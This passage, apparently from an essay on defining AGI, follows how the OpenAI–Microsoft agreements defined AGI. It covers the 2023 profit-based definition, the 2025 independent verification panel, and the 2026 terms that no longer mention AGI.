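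The charter's definition was too vague to settle such a dispute. In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies defined AGI financially: OpenAI would achieve it only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to verify than intelligence, but it has poor construct validity, because a company might earn $100 billion from advertising on a mediocre chatbot or lose money on a highly intelligent system that costs too much to run.

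On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement with Microsoft under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's models until AGI, and its rights to confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The panel reduced the risk that OpenAI would declare AGI for its own benefit. But it could not settle what AGI means, and experts as well informed as Chen and their critics might disagree about the same evidence.

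In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged. In April, Microsoft (2026) announced terms that do not mention AGI or the panel. Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads that phrase as the end of the AGI clause, and The Verge agreed that the clause had ended. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported another revision in July, but the loss of exclusivity it describes was already in the April terms.
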